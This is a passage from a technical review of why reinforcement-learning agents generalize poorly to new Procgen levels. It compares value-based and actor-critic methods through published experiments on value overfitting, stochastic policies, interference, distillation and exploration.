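Both papers compare these agents on all 16 games under the easy protocol. They express each agent's return as a percentage of PPO's in the same game and average the percentages across games, so PPO scores 100.

| Agent | Training, Raileanu and Fergus | Test, Raileanu and Fergus | Training, Moon and colleagues | Test, Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
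| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 | 136.7 | 160.3 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 | 104.4 | 136.7 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 | 99.7 | 129.9 |

In the first pair of columns, DAAC and IDAAC score lower than PPG on the training levels but higher on new ones, as one would expect if separation helps transfer. In the second pair, PPG scores higher than both on new levels. Using one set of hyperparameters for all games, Moon and colleagues found that DAAC and IDAAC barely differed from PPO on the training levels. IDAAC still scored 30 per cent higher than PPO on new levels, which again points to better transfer.

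These averages give a lot of weight to games in which PPO scores close to zero. In BigFish, Moon and colleagues measured a test return of 15.3 for DAAC and 3.4 for PPO. That game alone accounts for about 22 points of DAAC's 37-point lead over PPO.

Raileanu and Fergus tested the role of the value gradients more directly with two variants of DAAC. One kept the separate value network but had the policy network predict values instead of advantages. The other used a single network for the policy, values and advantages. On most games, both variants scored clearly lower than DAAC on new levels. They also scored lower on the training levels, so part of DAAC's benefit is that it learns the training levels better.

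Another of their tests is relevant to whether memorized features lead to bad actions. They took 1,000 screens from 20 training levels and gave each screen ten new backgrounds. The features and predicted advantages of DAAC and IDAAC changed less than the features and predicted values of PPO and PPG, but the action probabilities showed no significant difference between the agents. Raileanu and Fergus consider that last comparison inconclusive because some of Procgen's actions have the same effect, so two policies can assign different probabilities and still behave alike. The test therefore shows that separation makes the features less sensitive to backgrounds, but not that the agents choose better actions as a result.

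Jiang and colleagues point out that a value-based agent can't use this remedy, because it picks whichever action has the highest estimated value. Rainbow comes closest by splitting each value estimate into a part for the state and a part for the action, but both parts draw on the same features. If a separate network chose the actions, the agent would be an actor-critic.

This could explain why EDE lost more on new levels of Jumper, Leaper and Ninja than policy-gradient agents with similar training returns. Climber also fits this pattern if we use the PPG score from Moon and colleagues' own run, which was 8.1 on new levels, close to IDAAC's 8.3 and well above EDE's 5.7. Raileanu and Fergus reported only 2.8 for PPG. They chose three of these games, Climber, Jumper and Ninja, to show memorized opening values, because the screen shows only part of the level and the levels vary in length. The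 match is suggestive, but it rests on one value-based agent that differs from the others in many ways.

### Training the critic later

Moon and colleagues agree that critics memorize, but they propose a different remedy. To measure how much learning about one state helps with another, they compared the parameter updates that would reduce each state's value error. They call the cosine of the angle between the two updates stiffness. Stiffness near 1 means that the updates point in nearly the same direction, and negative stiffness means that a small update that reduces one error increases the other. They trained PPG agents on between 1 and 200 levels, and in most games average stiffness fell as the number of levels rose. They interpret this as memorization, since each level gets a smaller share of the data. However, the evidence is indirect, because low stiffness shows that little learning carries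 over from one state to another but not which features the network uses.

They next tried two ways of restraining PPG's value network, lowering its discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995 and penalizing large value estimates. Each raised the training and test scores by about 10 points on a scale where PPO scores 100.

The effect of lowering the discount factor doesn't fit easily with an explanation based on level length. At 0.995, the two Ninja levels have values of 8.9 and 7.8, which are further apart than at 0.999. This should have given the critic more level-specific detail to memorize, yet scores on new levels rose on average. A lower discount factor also makes values depend less on distant and uncertain rewards, and this benefit may have outweighed the effect of the larger gap between levels.

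The study's own agent, delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), goes back to a single shared network. It trains the policy for 32 rounds while a penalty limits changes to the value estimates. It then trains the value estimates on all the data from those rounds, about half a million steps, while a penalty limits changes to the policy. DCPG scored 148.9 in training and 184.5 on new levels, more than PPG, DAAC or IDAAC in the same study. Its critic also had higher stiffness than PPG's in 12 of the 16 games.

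In a further experiment, Moon and colleagues gave DCPG a second value network, trained without delay, and used it only to compute advantages. The delayed critic then affected only the shared features. This agent scored 174.4 on new levels, still above PPG's 160.3, so the delayed critic improves the features themselves.

These results are evidence against the idea that an agent generalizes poorly whenever value learning shapes its policy's features. DCPG's features come largely from value learning, yet it generalizes better than the agents with separate networks. Generalization seems to depend instead on when the values are updated and on how much data. Value-based agents can already learn from a lot of data, as EDE does with its buffer of a million transitions. But they can't improve their policy between value updates, as DCPG can, because their policy changes only when their values do.

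### Tests on value-based agents

Jiang and colleagues directly tested how hidden levels affect value-based agents. They first asked whether it helps to learn a distribution of returns instead of a single number. For the two Ninja openings, a distributional agent can correctly predict that the return will be either about 7.9 or about 6.1 without knowing which level it is in. QR-DQN, which learns such a distribution, did better than plain DQN on new Procgen levels. The largest gains came from changing how the agent explored during training.

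Jiang and colleagues conclude that value overfitting is a real problem that distributional learning can reduce. The experiment is compatible with this but doesn't establish it. A distributional network can still lower its training error by memorizing backgrounds, because recognizing the level lets it replace a wide prediction with a narrow one. QR-DQN also beats DQN on ordinary Atari games, where nobody tests the agent on unseen levels, so its lead on Procgen may have other causes. Showing that value overfitting fell would require measuring how much both agents' value estimates depend on the background, as Raileanu and Fergus did for PPO.

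The second test dealt with learning the training levels. Bootstrapping relies on the current state containing everything needed to predict what follows. If screens from two levels look alike but lead to different returns, the agent builds its targets from estimates that mix the two. Jiang and colleagues suggest that policy-gradient agents are less affected because they can learn from the rewards of a whole run of steps. The difference is one of degree, since PPO also bootstraps and the value-based agents in their study add up three real rewards before bootstrapping.

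To test whether this was holding the value-based agents back, Jiang and colleagues converted each training level's number into a list of 64 values and fed it into the last layers of the Q-network. DQN could learn single levels about as fast as PPO, so with this information it should in principle have been able to learn all 200 separately. The researchers didn't expect the numbers to help on new levels, where they carry no meaning. To their surprise, the numbers didn't improve the training return either.

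This is good evidence that not knowing the level isn't the main reason value-based agents learn their training levels badly. That uncertainty can't explain EDE's poor training scores in Miner or CoinRun, for instance. The result doesn't rule out that the value-based agents were already telling the training levels apart by their backgrounds, which is what value overfitting would look like. In that case, the numbers gave them no new information. The test also doesn't show what happens on a new level, where the familiar backgrounds are missing. Value overfitting is therefore unlikely to cause the poor learning, but it could still cause poor transfer.

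### When one fixed choice is risky

An agent with sensible value estimates can still do badly if it always takes the action with the highest estimate. For example, each level of a game might have two doors, A and B, only one of which leads out. A sign shows which, but the agent can't interpret the signs on new levels and knows only that door A is right in 60 per cent of levels. It has ten tries and doesn't remember what it has already tried.

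If the agent always chooses A, it gets out of 60 per cent of the levels and fails all ten tries in the others. If it tosses a coin each time, it fails only when it picks the wrong door ten times in a row, so it succeeds in $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or 99.9 per cent, of levels. Randomness helps here because the agent has repeated tries. With only one, it would succeed in 60 per cent of levels by choosing A and 50 per cent by tossing a coin. An agent with ten tries and a memory could do better still by trying A once and then B.

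Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) generalized this point in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a decision problem in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. In a partially observed MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees only part of the state. The door game is an ordinary MDP for anyone who can interpret the signs, because the screen shows which door is right. An agent that can't interpret them doesn't know which door is right, so for that agent the game is effectively a POMDP.

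They call the problem that such an agent really faces the epistemic POMDP, because what is hidden follows from the limits of the agent's knowledge. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything the training levels revealed. Many possible games $\mathcal{M}$ fit that evidence and differ only in how unseen levels work, and $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ gives the probability of each. An episode of the epistemic POMDP begins by drawing one game from this distribution. The full state is the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s)$, but the agent sees only $s$. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the return of a policy $\pi$ in this problem equals its expected return at test time:

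$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{\text{po}}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M})}\left[ J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D} \right]$$

The proof is short because both sides average the same returns over the same possible games. It assumes that the real game comes from the distribution $P(\mathcal{M})$ the agent started with. The best policy for new levels is then the best policy for the epistemic POMDP. Optimal policies for POMDPs in general use memory, and the best policy without memory may have to choose actions at random. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't need memory or randomness.

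Training gives an agent little reason to learn this more cautious behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues describe a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can follow a map, or it can look through every window, a method that works 95 per cent of the time. The robot learns to interpret every map of the training zoos perfectly, so there following the map is always better. In a new zoo it may misinterpret the map, and if maps now lead it to the otters less than 95 per cent of the time, looking through the windows would be safer.

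They also prove that a policy can be optimal in almost all the possible games and still do worse than random play on average. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99 per cent of the possible games and loses 199 points per step in the rest, while doing nothing earns zero. Always taking the action is optimal in 99 per cent of games but loses 1 point per step on average. An agent that picks between the two at random loses only half a point per step.

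Their experiment with DQN turned image classification into a game. The agent saw a picture of a piece of clothing and had to choose its category from ten. A wrong answer lost the agent 1 point, and it had to guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times. DQN trained on 10,000 pictures. On a new picture, it was either right at once or repeated the same wrong answer until it ran out of guesses. Poor exploration can't explain this result, because DQN's replay buffer held every possible answer to every training picture from the start.

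Ghosh and colleagues compared plain DQN with an agent that used the same DQN for its first answer and guessed at random if that was wrong. Both did equally well on the training pictures, but the partly random agent did better on new ones. They used identical estimates, so the difference came entirely from how they chose their actions. After a wrong first answer, random guessing loses about 9 points on average, compared with 20 for repeating the mistake. An agent that ruled out one category after another also beat plain DQN.

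### Value-based agents can act randomly too

The experiment shows a weakness of deterministic choice, and value-based agents don't have to choose deterministically. They take random actions during training and could keep doing so in tests. Ghosh and colleagues argue that any method, value-based or not, will tend towards a deterministic policy if it treats the problem as an ordinary MDP. A PPO agent that has learned to choose door A almost every time does no better than a greedy agent.

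The amount of randomness matters, however. In the door game, an agent that prefers A but acts randomly 5 per cent of the time chooses B on one try in 40. Over ten tries, this raises its success rate only from 60 to 69 per cent. A PPO agent that chooses B 10 per cent of the time succeeds in 86 per cent of levels over the same number of tries.

Being equally random everywhere doesn't help either. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a branching path whose exit is at either the far left or the far right. The best agent without memory picks a side at random at the first fork and then keeps to it. With ten forks, it finds the exit on half of its attempts, while an agent that chooses at random at every fork succeeds about once in a thousand. A fixed rate of random actions or a general entropy bonus doesn't make an agent random at the first fork and consistent afterward, because neither depends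 on the information the agent has.

Value estimates are also hard to turn into useful probabilities. The softmax, a common method, makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value. In the Ninja example, the averaged estimates of 6.95 for moving right and 6.88 for standing still would give probabilities of 52 and 48 per cent, so the agent would stand still almost half the time. Dividing the values by 0.01 first would make it move right almost every time. A policy-gradient agent doesn't need a well-chosen divisor like this because it learns its probabilities directly.

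Ghosh and colleagues built LEEP, an agent that acts randomly mainly where it lacks knowledge. It trains four PPO policies on overlapping samples of the 200 training levels and penalizes disagreement between them. It combines the policies by taking the highest probability any of them gives each action, then rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1. If one policy gives left 90 per cent and right 10 per cent, and the other three give the reverse, the combined policy chooses each half the time. If all four give left 90 per cent and right 10 per cent, it goes left 90 per cent of the time.

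LEEP beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO in Maze, but by less than LEEP did. When PPO trained on only 50 Maze levels, its score on new levels fell until it was worse than its initial random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. These results support the idea that misplaced confidence hurts agents on new levels. But LEEP is made of PPO agents, and the agent that became worse than random was also PPO, so the results give no reason to think that value-based agents suffer more.

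Whether how agents choose actions explains any of the gap between the families depends on how researchers ran their tests, and most of them don't report this. Raileanu and Fergus, Moon and colleagues, and Ghosh and colleagues don't state whether their agents sampled actions on Procgen or took the most probable one. Jiang and colleagues list the rate at which DQN and QR-DQN took random actions in training, but their Procgen settings don't include a rule for choosing actions in tests.

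Judging by Keshari's audit of released code, the usual comparison is between a policy that samples its actions and one that is nearly greedy. Keshari's results in Miner and FruitBot showed that this difference can favour either side. A fair test would run trained agents from both families on the same new levels, using both greedy and random action selection for each.

Jiang and colleagues did have both agents choose actions by the same rule at test time, in a much simpler experiment on a grid of 25 squares. The Q-learning agent and the policy-gradient agent trained from one starting square and were tested from another, always taking their preferred action in the test. The policy-gradient agent still did better on average than the Q-learning agent that had explored with the epsilon-greedy rule. Both agents stored their numbers in a table, so there were no pictures to memorize. Neither value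 overfitting nor randomness at test time can explain the difference, at least in that experiment.

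## How far learning about one state changes others

A neural network uses the same weights for all its predictions, so it can't keep states separate as a table does. An update that raises the value of one screen also changes the values of other screens, especially similar ones. Interference is how much an update for one state changes the predictions for other states.

In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) argue that bootstrapping reduces interference. In their account, a network that learns values by bootstrapping comes to store its training states almost separately, much like a lookup table, so what it has learned helps little on an unfamiliar screen. They expect this effect to be weaker with policy gradients. If they are right, value-based agents could generalize worse even in games where the screen shows the whole level.

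### Too little interference and too much

An agent needs interference to generalize, even though the word suggests a fault. If training never changed the predictions for unfamiliar screens, the agent would play new levels as badly as an untrained network. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) therefore uses interference as a proxy for generalization, but notes that a network with a lot of interference may still extrapolate wrongly.

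Too much interference makes bootstrapping unstable, because the target includes the same network's estimate of the next state's value. Suppose a state's value is too low, and an update raises it by 1 but also raises the next state's value by 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target rises by 0.495, so the gap between estimate and target shrinks by only 0.505. If the next state's value rises by 1.1 instead, the target rises by 1.089 and the gap grows by 0.089.

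Chen and colleagues describe how this happens in DQN. The network has a separate output for each action, so raising the value of moving right on one screen also raises the value of moving right on the next, similar screen, while the values of the other actions change little. The inflated value then enters the target. Chen and colleagues measured a strong bias in these targets towards repeating the previous action.

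Experiments on ordinary benchmarks also link interference to poor learning. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, found that learning one segment of a game often increased prediction errors elsewhere. Scores levelled off because the network couldn't learn later segments without spoiling the play that led to them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, found that interference correlated with unstable performance across various network architectures. Some researchers therefore try to reduce interference. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) changes the activation functions in DQN and Rainbow to make their updates more local.

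A simulation by Lyle and colleagues shows the dangers of updates that spread too little or too widely between states. Fifty states form a circle, the agent always moves to the next one, and one state gives a reward. The learner updates its values for only 40 of the states. When updates barely spread to neighbouring states, the learner fits those 40 but predicts zero for the other ten. When updates spread widely, it does better on the ten as long as it learns from complete returns. With bootstrapping and a discount factor of 0.99, wide spreading makes the estimates diverge.

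### Why bootstrapping learns sharp differences first

The trouble might start with sharp jumps in the estimates that the correct values don't have. In the corridor with the coin, the first reward raises the estimate only in square C, so the estimates contain such a jump for a while. An agent that waited for the complete return could set all three values after one successful walk.

Lyle and colleagues work this out for a table of values and a fixed policy. Let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and let $R$ be the list of expected rewards. The correct values satisfy $V^\pi = R + \gamma P V^\pi$. Temporal-difference learning, the general name for bootstrapped value learning, moves every estimate towards its target. If the steps are very small, the estimates change at the rate

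$$\frac{dV_t}{dt} = R + \gamma P V_t - V_t$$

Subtracting the equation for the correct values leaves an equation for the error, $e_t = V_t - V^\pi$:

$$\frac{de_t}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)\, e_t$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of $P$ is a pattern of numbers over the states that $P$ only rescales, so that $Pv = \lambda v$. The number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $P$ has a full set of eigenvectors with real eigenvalues, any error is a sum of such patterns, and each one shrinks at its own rate. The amount $c$ of a pattern in the error after time $t$ is

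$$c(t) = e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}\, c(0)$$

The eigenvalue measures how smooth the pattern is. With an eigenvalue of 1, the error is the same in every state the agent can pass between. With an eigenvalue of 0, the expected error at the next state is zero whatever the error is now, and with an eigenvalue of −1, the error changes sign at every step. When the agent learns from complete returns, the equation is $de_t/dt = -e_t$, so every pattern shrinks as $e^{-t}$. The table gives the share of the error that remains at $t = 10$ with a discount factor of 0.99. At a learning rate of 0.1, $t = 10$ is about 100 updates of every state.

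| Eigenvalue | Error left with bootstrapping | Error left with complete returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 34% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| 0 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| −1 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Smooth errors last because the targets contain them too. With a discount factor of 0.99, if every estimate is too low by 10, every target is too low by 9.9, leaving the update a difference of only 0.1 to correct. Bootstrapping mostly slows learning of the smooth part of the value function, and it speeds up learning only for patterns with negative eigenvalues.

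For example, suppose an agent jumps at random between two states, and its value estimates are too low by 3 in one and by 1 in the other. This error combines an average shortfall of 2, with eigenvalue 1, and a deviation of 1 from that average in each state, with eigenvalue 0. By $t = 10$, bootstrapping has almost completely removed the deviation, but both estimates are still about 1.8 too low. A shared shortfall wouldn't change which state looks better, so correcting it slowly need not directly cause bad actions.

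The delay depends on how far ahead the agent bootstraps. If its targets add up $n$ real rewards before bootstrapping, the same derivation gives a rate of $1 - (\gamma\lambda)^n$. With three rewards, as in the value-based agents of Jiang and colleagues, 74 per cent of the smoothest error would remain instead of 90 per cent. With 50 rewards, only 2 per cent would remain. PPO's critic combines rewards over longer runs of steps, so by this derivation it should learn the smooth part of the values faster than DQN does.

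### From early targets to lasting features

Unlike a table, a network has features, and Lyle and colleagues argue that poor early targets can damage them. While the targets differ sharply between neighbouring states, the network needs features that separate those states. The targets later become smoother, but the network may keep these features.

To show that this can happen, Lyle and colleagues trained networks first on rapidly varying functions and then on an actual value function. The networks interpolated badly between the states they had trained on. The rapidly varying functions were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is in a DQN agent. The mathematics doesn't settle this either. Lyle and colleagues derive a further term for the effect of finite training steps on a network's gradients, and acknowledge that part of it seems to favour similar updates in neighbouring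 states. They need the sharp early targets to explain why the network would still end up resembling a table.

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, suggest another way bootstrapping could reduce interference. An example is a sequence of six states with no rewards and a discount factor of 1. If their value estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each of the first five is 1 below its target, and an update that raises them together helps them all. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign, so raising all the values helps some states and harms others. Training can limit the harm by making the states affect one another less. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, networks that had strong interference and whose errors often changed sign scored much worse than others.

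Bengio and colleagues also trained a network to learn the values of an expert Ms. Pac-Man player, varying how much the targets relied on bootstrapping. Updates for neighbouring frames became more alike as the targets came closer to complete returns. This is good evidence that bootstrapping itself affects interference, since the network learned from the same expert data in each case.

### Measuring interference with update rank

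To measure interference in trained agents, Lyle and colleagues sampled a set of transitions. Starting from the same weights each time, they trained the network for one step on a single transition and recorded how its predictions changed at every state in the set. The results form a matrix with one row per update:

$$A_{i,j} = V_{\theta_i}(x_j) - V_\theta(x_j)$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights and $\theta_i$ is the weights after a step on transition $i$. The update rank is the number of independent patterns in the matrix, leaving out those less than a tenth as strong as the strongest. In a lookup table, each update changes only its own state, so the matrix has as many independent rows as there are states. If a network had only one weight, every update would produce the same pattern of changes, differing at most in size, so the matrix would have a rank of one. A network with a high update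 rank treats its states much as a table would.

In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN's update rank started low, rose considerably within 5 million frames of play, and ended higher than an untrained network's. When DQN trained without rewards, so that the correct values contained no sharp differences, its update rank stayed low. A distributional agent gave similar results. These results fit the account, but removing the rewards changes more than the targets. An agent without rewards doesn't learn to play, so it may also see a narrower range of screens.

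To compare value learning with policy gradients, Lyle and colleagues trained PPO and DAAC on 10 levels of each Procgen game, with four runs. DAAC separates the actor from the critic to keep memorized values out of the policy. In every game, DAAC's critic had a markedly higher update rank early in training than the networks that learned from policy gradients. The critic's rank often stayed higher throughout, though in some games the actors' rank overtook it later. In several games, including BigFish, Heist and Miner, DAAC's actor began with a clearly lower update rank than PPO's actor, whose features also learn from the critic's errors.

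These results come from comparing parts of actor-critic agents, not from comparing DQN with PPO. They suggest that value gradients make a policy's features more like a lookup table. If so, ordinary PPO should have a milder form of the same problem.

The measure also works differently for values and policies. For a value network, the matrix records whether each prediction rose or fell. For a policy network, it records only how far the action probabilities moved, which is never negative. Losing the sign can by itself lower the rank. Suppose one update changes the predictions for two states by 1 and −0.9, and another changes them by 0.9 and 1. The two patterns are independent and equally strong, so the update rank is 2. Without the minus sign, the second pattern is only about a twentieth as strong as the first, and the update rank falls to 1. This affects comparisons between an actor and a critic,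 but not the comparison between the actors of PPO and DAAC.

It is also unclear whether the critic's high update rank comes from bootstrapping or simply from having to predict values. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* supports the second explanation. When PPO had separate actor and critic networks on Procgen, the critic's features carried 35 per cent more information about which training level the agent was in than a shared network's features did, and the actor's carried 20 per cent less. The proposed reason is that levels can have different values but the same right action, as the two Ninja levels do. A critic trained on complete returns, without bootstrapping, would also have to distinguish such levels.

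### Does low interference mean poor transfer?

Update rank describes how learning spreads among states the agent has already met. The account can explain test scores only if low interference among those states also predicts poor play on new levels. Bengio and colleagues looked for this link using agents that had to identify a partly hidden picture. An agent started with a small window in the centre, could move it to reveal more, and could guess among ten categories. An episode ended with a correct guess or after 20 steps. They trained REINFORCE and a form of DQN on between 20 and 50,000 pictures and tested both on new ones.

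Given enough training pictures, the DQN networks with less interference tended to have larger generalization gaps. Ordinary image classifiers showed the opposite pattern, and REINFORCE mostly showed no strong pattern at any one training set size. When all sizes were combined, the correlation for DQN was too weak to show a clear trend, and the number of training pictures accounted for almost all the differences in the gap. The experiment is some evidence that low interference is a sign of memorization in value-based agents, but it suggests that interference may mean something different in a policy network. Comparing interference between the two families may therefore not show which generalizes better.

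The results for quantile regression also seem at odds with the account. Lyle and colleagues trained networks with several methods on data from a trained Atari agent, and quantile regression tended to produce the highest update rank. Yet QR-DQN, which uses quantile regression, scored higher than DQN on new Procgen levels. The settings differ too much for this to refute the account, but a higher update rank evidently doesn't have to come with a lower test score.

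Not all studies find that bootstrapping makes neighbouring states more distinct. *DR3* (2021) reports that the product of the features of consecutive state-action pairs kept growing under bootstrapping, but levelled off at a small value under ordinary regression. A larger product can mean that the features point in more similar directions, or just that they have grown in size. The product also describes the features, while update rank describes changes in the output. Both findings may therefore be correct, but together they make it harder to claim that bootstrapping simply makes a network behave like a table.

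*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) proposes almost the reverse explanation for value errors on unseen data. The study used simulated robots and measured the critic's errors on transitions held back from training. In small networks, larger training batches reduced errors on the training data but increased them on the held-back data. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor targets, arguing that a small network can't keep its predictions for different transitions separate, so fitting some transitions makes the targets for others less accurate. Larger networks separated their predictions better and made smaller errors on both kinds of data.

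To test this, they trained another network only to copy the targets that the main network produced. Its errors on held-out data depended more on the main network's size than on its own. This supports their explanation, but the held-out transitions came from the same source as the training data, so separating states might improve predictions on them without helping on a new level.

*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compared bootstrapping with learning from complete returns more directly. Its agents moved boxes on a grid. In one test, agents that had practised moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the board had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In another, they had to move more boxes than in training. Bootstrapping was slightly better overall at combining old experience in these new ways, but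 network size mattered much more than the choice between the two methods. This suggests that bootstrapping does not always make networks generalize badly. However, these tests used new combinations of starts and goals, whereas Procgen tests agents on new scenery and layouts.

Interference might still help explain why DQN learns a single Procgen level about as fast as PPO but has trouble with 200 levels. If DQN learns about each state separately, practice on one level helps little on the others. But with too much interference, training on one level would make its value estimates for others less accurate. The scores alone can't distinguish these possibilities. A better test would be to train the same value network on many Procgen levels, once with bootstrapped targets and once with complete returns, and compare interference, training scores and test scores.

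### Copying a trained policy into a fresh network

If poor early targets do lasting damage to a network, a new network that never trains on them should generalize better. Lyle and colleagues tested this with policy distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the action probabilities of a trained agent (the teacher). The teachers were the PPO agents trained on 10 levels of each Procgen game. The students did no value learning and trained on states the teachers had visited.

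The students scored clearly better than their teachers on new levels of BigFish, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber. Across the benchmark, their generalization gaps were no larger than the teachers'. A student trained on its teacher's decisions on the same few levels can therefore learn behaviour that transfers better than the teacher's. Lyle and colleagues attribute the improvement to training without bootstrapped gradients and with fixed targets.

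The experiment can't separate the effect of bootstrapping from that of the changing data and policy during training, which could harm a PPO agent's features even without bootstrapping. The teachers were policy-gradient agents, so the result shows a weakness in PPO but doesn't show whether DQN has more to gain.

Lyle and colleagues distilled DQN agents on Atari, but tested robustness to altered screens instead of performance on new levels. Some students copied the teacher's action values and others copied its chosen actions. Both kinds kept to the same action more consistently than the teacher when the researchers added noise to the screen or blended two screens, and the students that copied actions were the most robust. Since neither kind bootstrapped, bootstrapping can't explain the difference between them. Values may be harder to learn in a way that carries over to altered screens, although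 the two kinds of student also used different training objectives.

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, consider the theory of Lyle and colleagues only an indirect explanation of why distillation helps. They prove, under strict assumptions, that averaging more students and training them on more varied states tightens the limit on how far a student can fall short on new levels. In a simulated robot-arm task, a single student scored 0.78 in new positions and the average of 100 students scored 0.98, although their training scores were the same. In a harder version, adding data from random starting poses in the same training levels raised a single student's score from 0.39 to 0.49.

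They also distilled a PPO agent that had learned to cross a grid of four rooms into students. Some students learned from the agent's play after a separate exploring agent had taken it to unusual starting points, and an average of ten of these students generalized significantly better than the agent. Students that learned only from the agent's ordinary play did worse on new layouts. None of the students bootstrapped, so the difference came from the range of states in their training data.

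## What the agent has tried, and what data it learns from

A reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own training data by playing. If it always takes the same route through its training levels, it learns little about the rest of them, and a new level may put it in a situation it has never practised. Jiang and colleagues argue that poor exploration is a large part of why value-based agents do badly on new levels. These agents usually use epsilon-greedy exploration, which takes no account of what they have already tried.

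### A grid with nothing to overfit

The best evidence for this comes from the 5-by-5 grid on which a policy-gradient agent beat an epsilon-greedy Q-learner. In training, the agent starts in one corner, and the goal is four steps away in the next corner along the same edge. Reaching the goal earns 2 points and ends the episode, and every other step loses the agent 0.04 points. The test changes only the starting square, which is now the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight steps away. The best training route uses only the five squares along one edge, so an agent can learn that route without learning anything about the other 20 squares.

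Jiang and colleagues compared four agents, each of which keeps its estimates or action preferences in a lookup table. They ran each agent 100 times, with 1,000 training episodes per run, at ten strengths of exploration. The results table ranks the agents, each at the strength that worked best for it in the test.

| Agent | Exploration | How far one update carries a reward back | Result from the test start |
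|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Epsilon-greedy | One step | Worst |
| Policy gradient | Samples from its policy, with an entropy bonus | The whole episode | Third |
| Sarsa(λ) | Epsilon-greedy | Many steps, with decreasing weight | Second |
| Q-learning | Upper confidence bound (UCB) | One step | Best |

Both Q-learners and the policy-gradient agent quickly learned the best route from the training start, so their different test results don't reflect different training returns. The UCB agent reliably found the best route from the test start as well. It chooses the action that maximizes

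$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent has taken that action in that state, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. The best value of $c$ was 45, which is very large for this game. After 10,000 steps, an action tried 100 times gets a bonus of almost 14, while no return can exceed 2. During training, the agent therefore mostly took the actions it had tried least. Q-learning can still find the best route from such data because it is off-policy, whereas an ordinary policy-gradient agent can't separate exploring from playing well to the same degree. Value-based agents that explore with the epsilon-greedy rule make little use of this advantage.

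The epsilon-greedy Q-learner did best when it acted randomly 90 per cent of the time, but it was still far behind the UCB and policy-gradient agents. Sarsa(λ) explored by the same rule and did much better. It is also value-based, but it learns the values of its current policy and uses each reward to update its estimates for many earlier steps at once. A single lucky walk from a distant square can therefore improve the estimates along the whole route. The one-step Q-learner has to pass through the same squares repeatedly to do this, and its learning rate shrinks over time, which probably made the late corrections too small to matter.

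Two of the three value-based agents beat the policy-gradient agent, so learning values can't explain why the epsilon-greedy Q-learner did worse. The grid suggests that the difference comes from how an agent explores and how far back its updates carry rewards. On Procgen too, PPO has the advantage over DQN that its updates carry rewards further back.

A second experiment changed the game's dynamics instead of the start. On a grid of 49 squares, a wind that was absent in training had a 40 per cent chance of blowing the agent two squares off course. The results were similar but more variable.

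### How EDE explores

An agent can't count visits in Procgen because it hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. EDE uses disagreement between its output heads instead.

Its network has shared layers that turn the screen into features, followed by five output heads. Each head predicts 200 quantiles of the return for every action. The heads start from different random weights and train on different random batches from the same replay buffer. Their predictions should become similar for situations that the buffer covers well and remain different for the rest. At each update, only one randomly chosen head also trains the shared layers, which would otherwise learn much faster than the heads.

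Disagreement between heads is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in returns that remains however much data the agent collects, for example because the opening screen doesn't show how long the level is. Let $\theta_{ij}$ be quantile $j$ from head $i$, for one action in one state, with $M$ heads and $N$ quantiles. Let $\bar\theta_j$ be the average of quantile $j$ over the heads, and let $Q$ be the average of everything. EDE estimates the two kinds of uncertainty as

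$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{NM} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left(\theta_{ij} - \bar\theta_j\right)^2, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{ale}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(\bar\theta_j - Q\right)^2$$

Suppose an agent has two heads that each predict two quantiles of the return. For moving right, both heads predict 6.1 and 7.9, so the average is 7, the aleatoric variance is 0.81 and the epistemic variance is zero. For jumping, one head predicts 6.1 and 7.9 and the other predicts 4.1 and 5.9. The average is 6 and the aleatoric variance is still 0.81, but the epistemic variance is 1 because the two heads' averages differ, which means the agent has something to learn by jumping.

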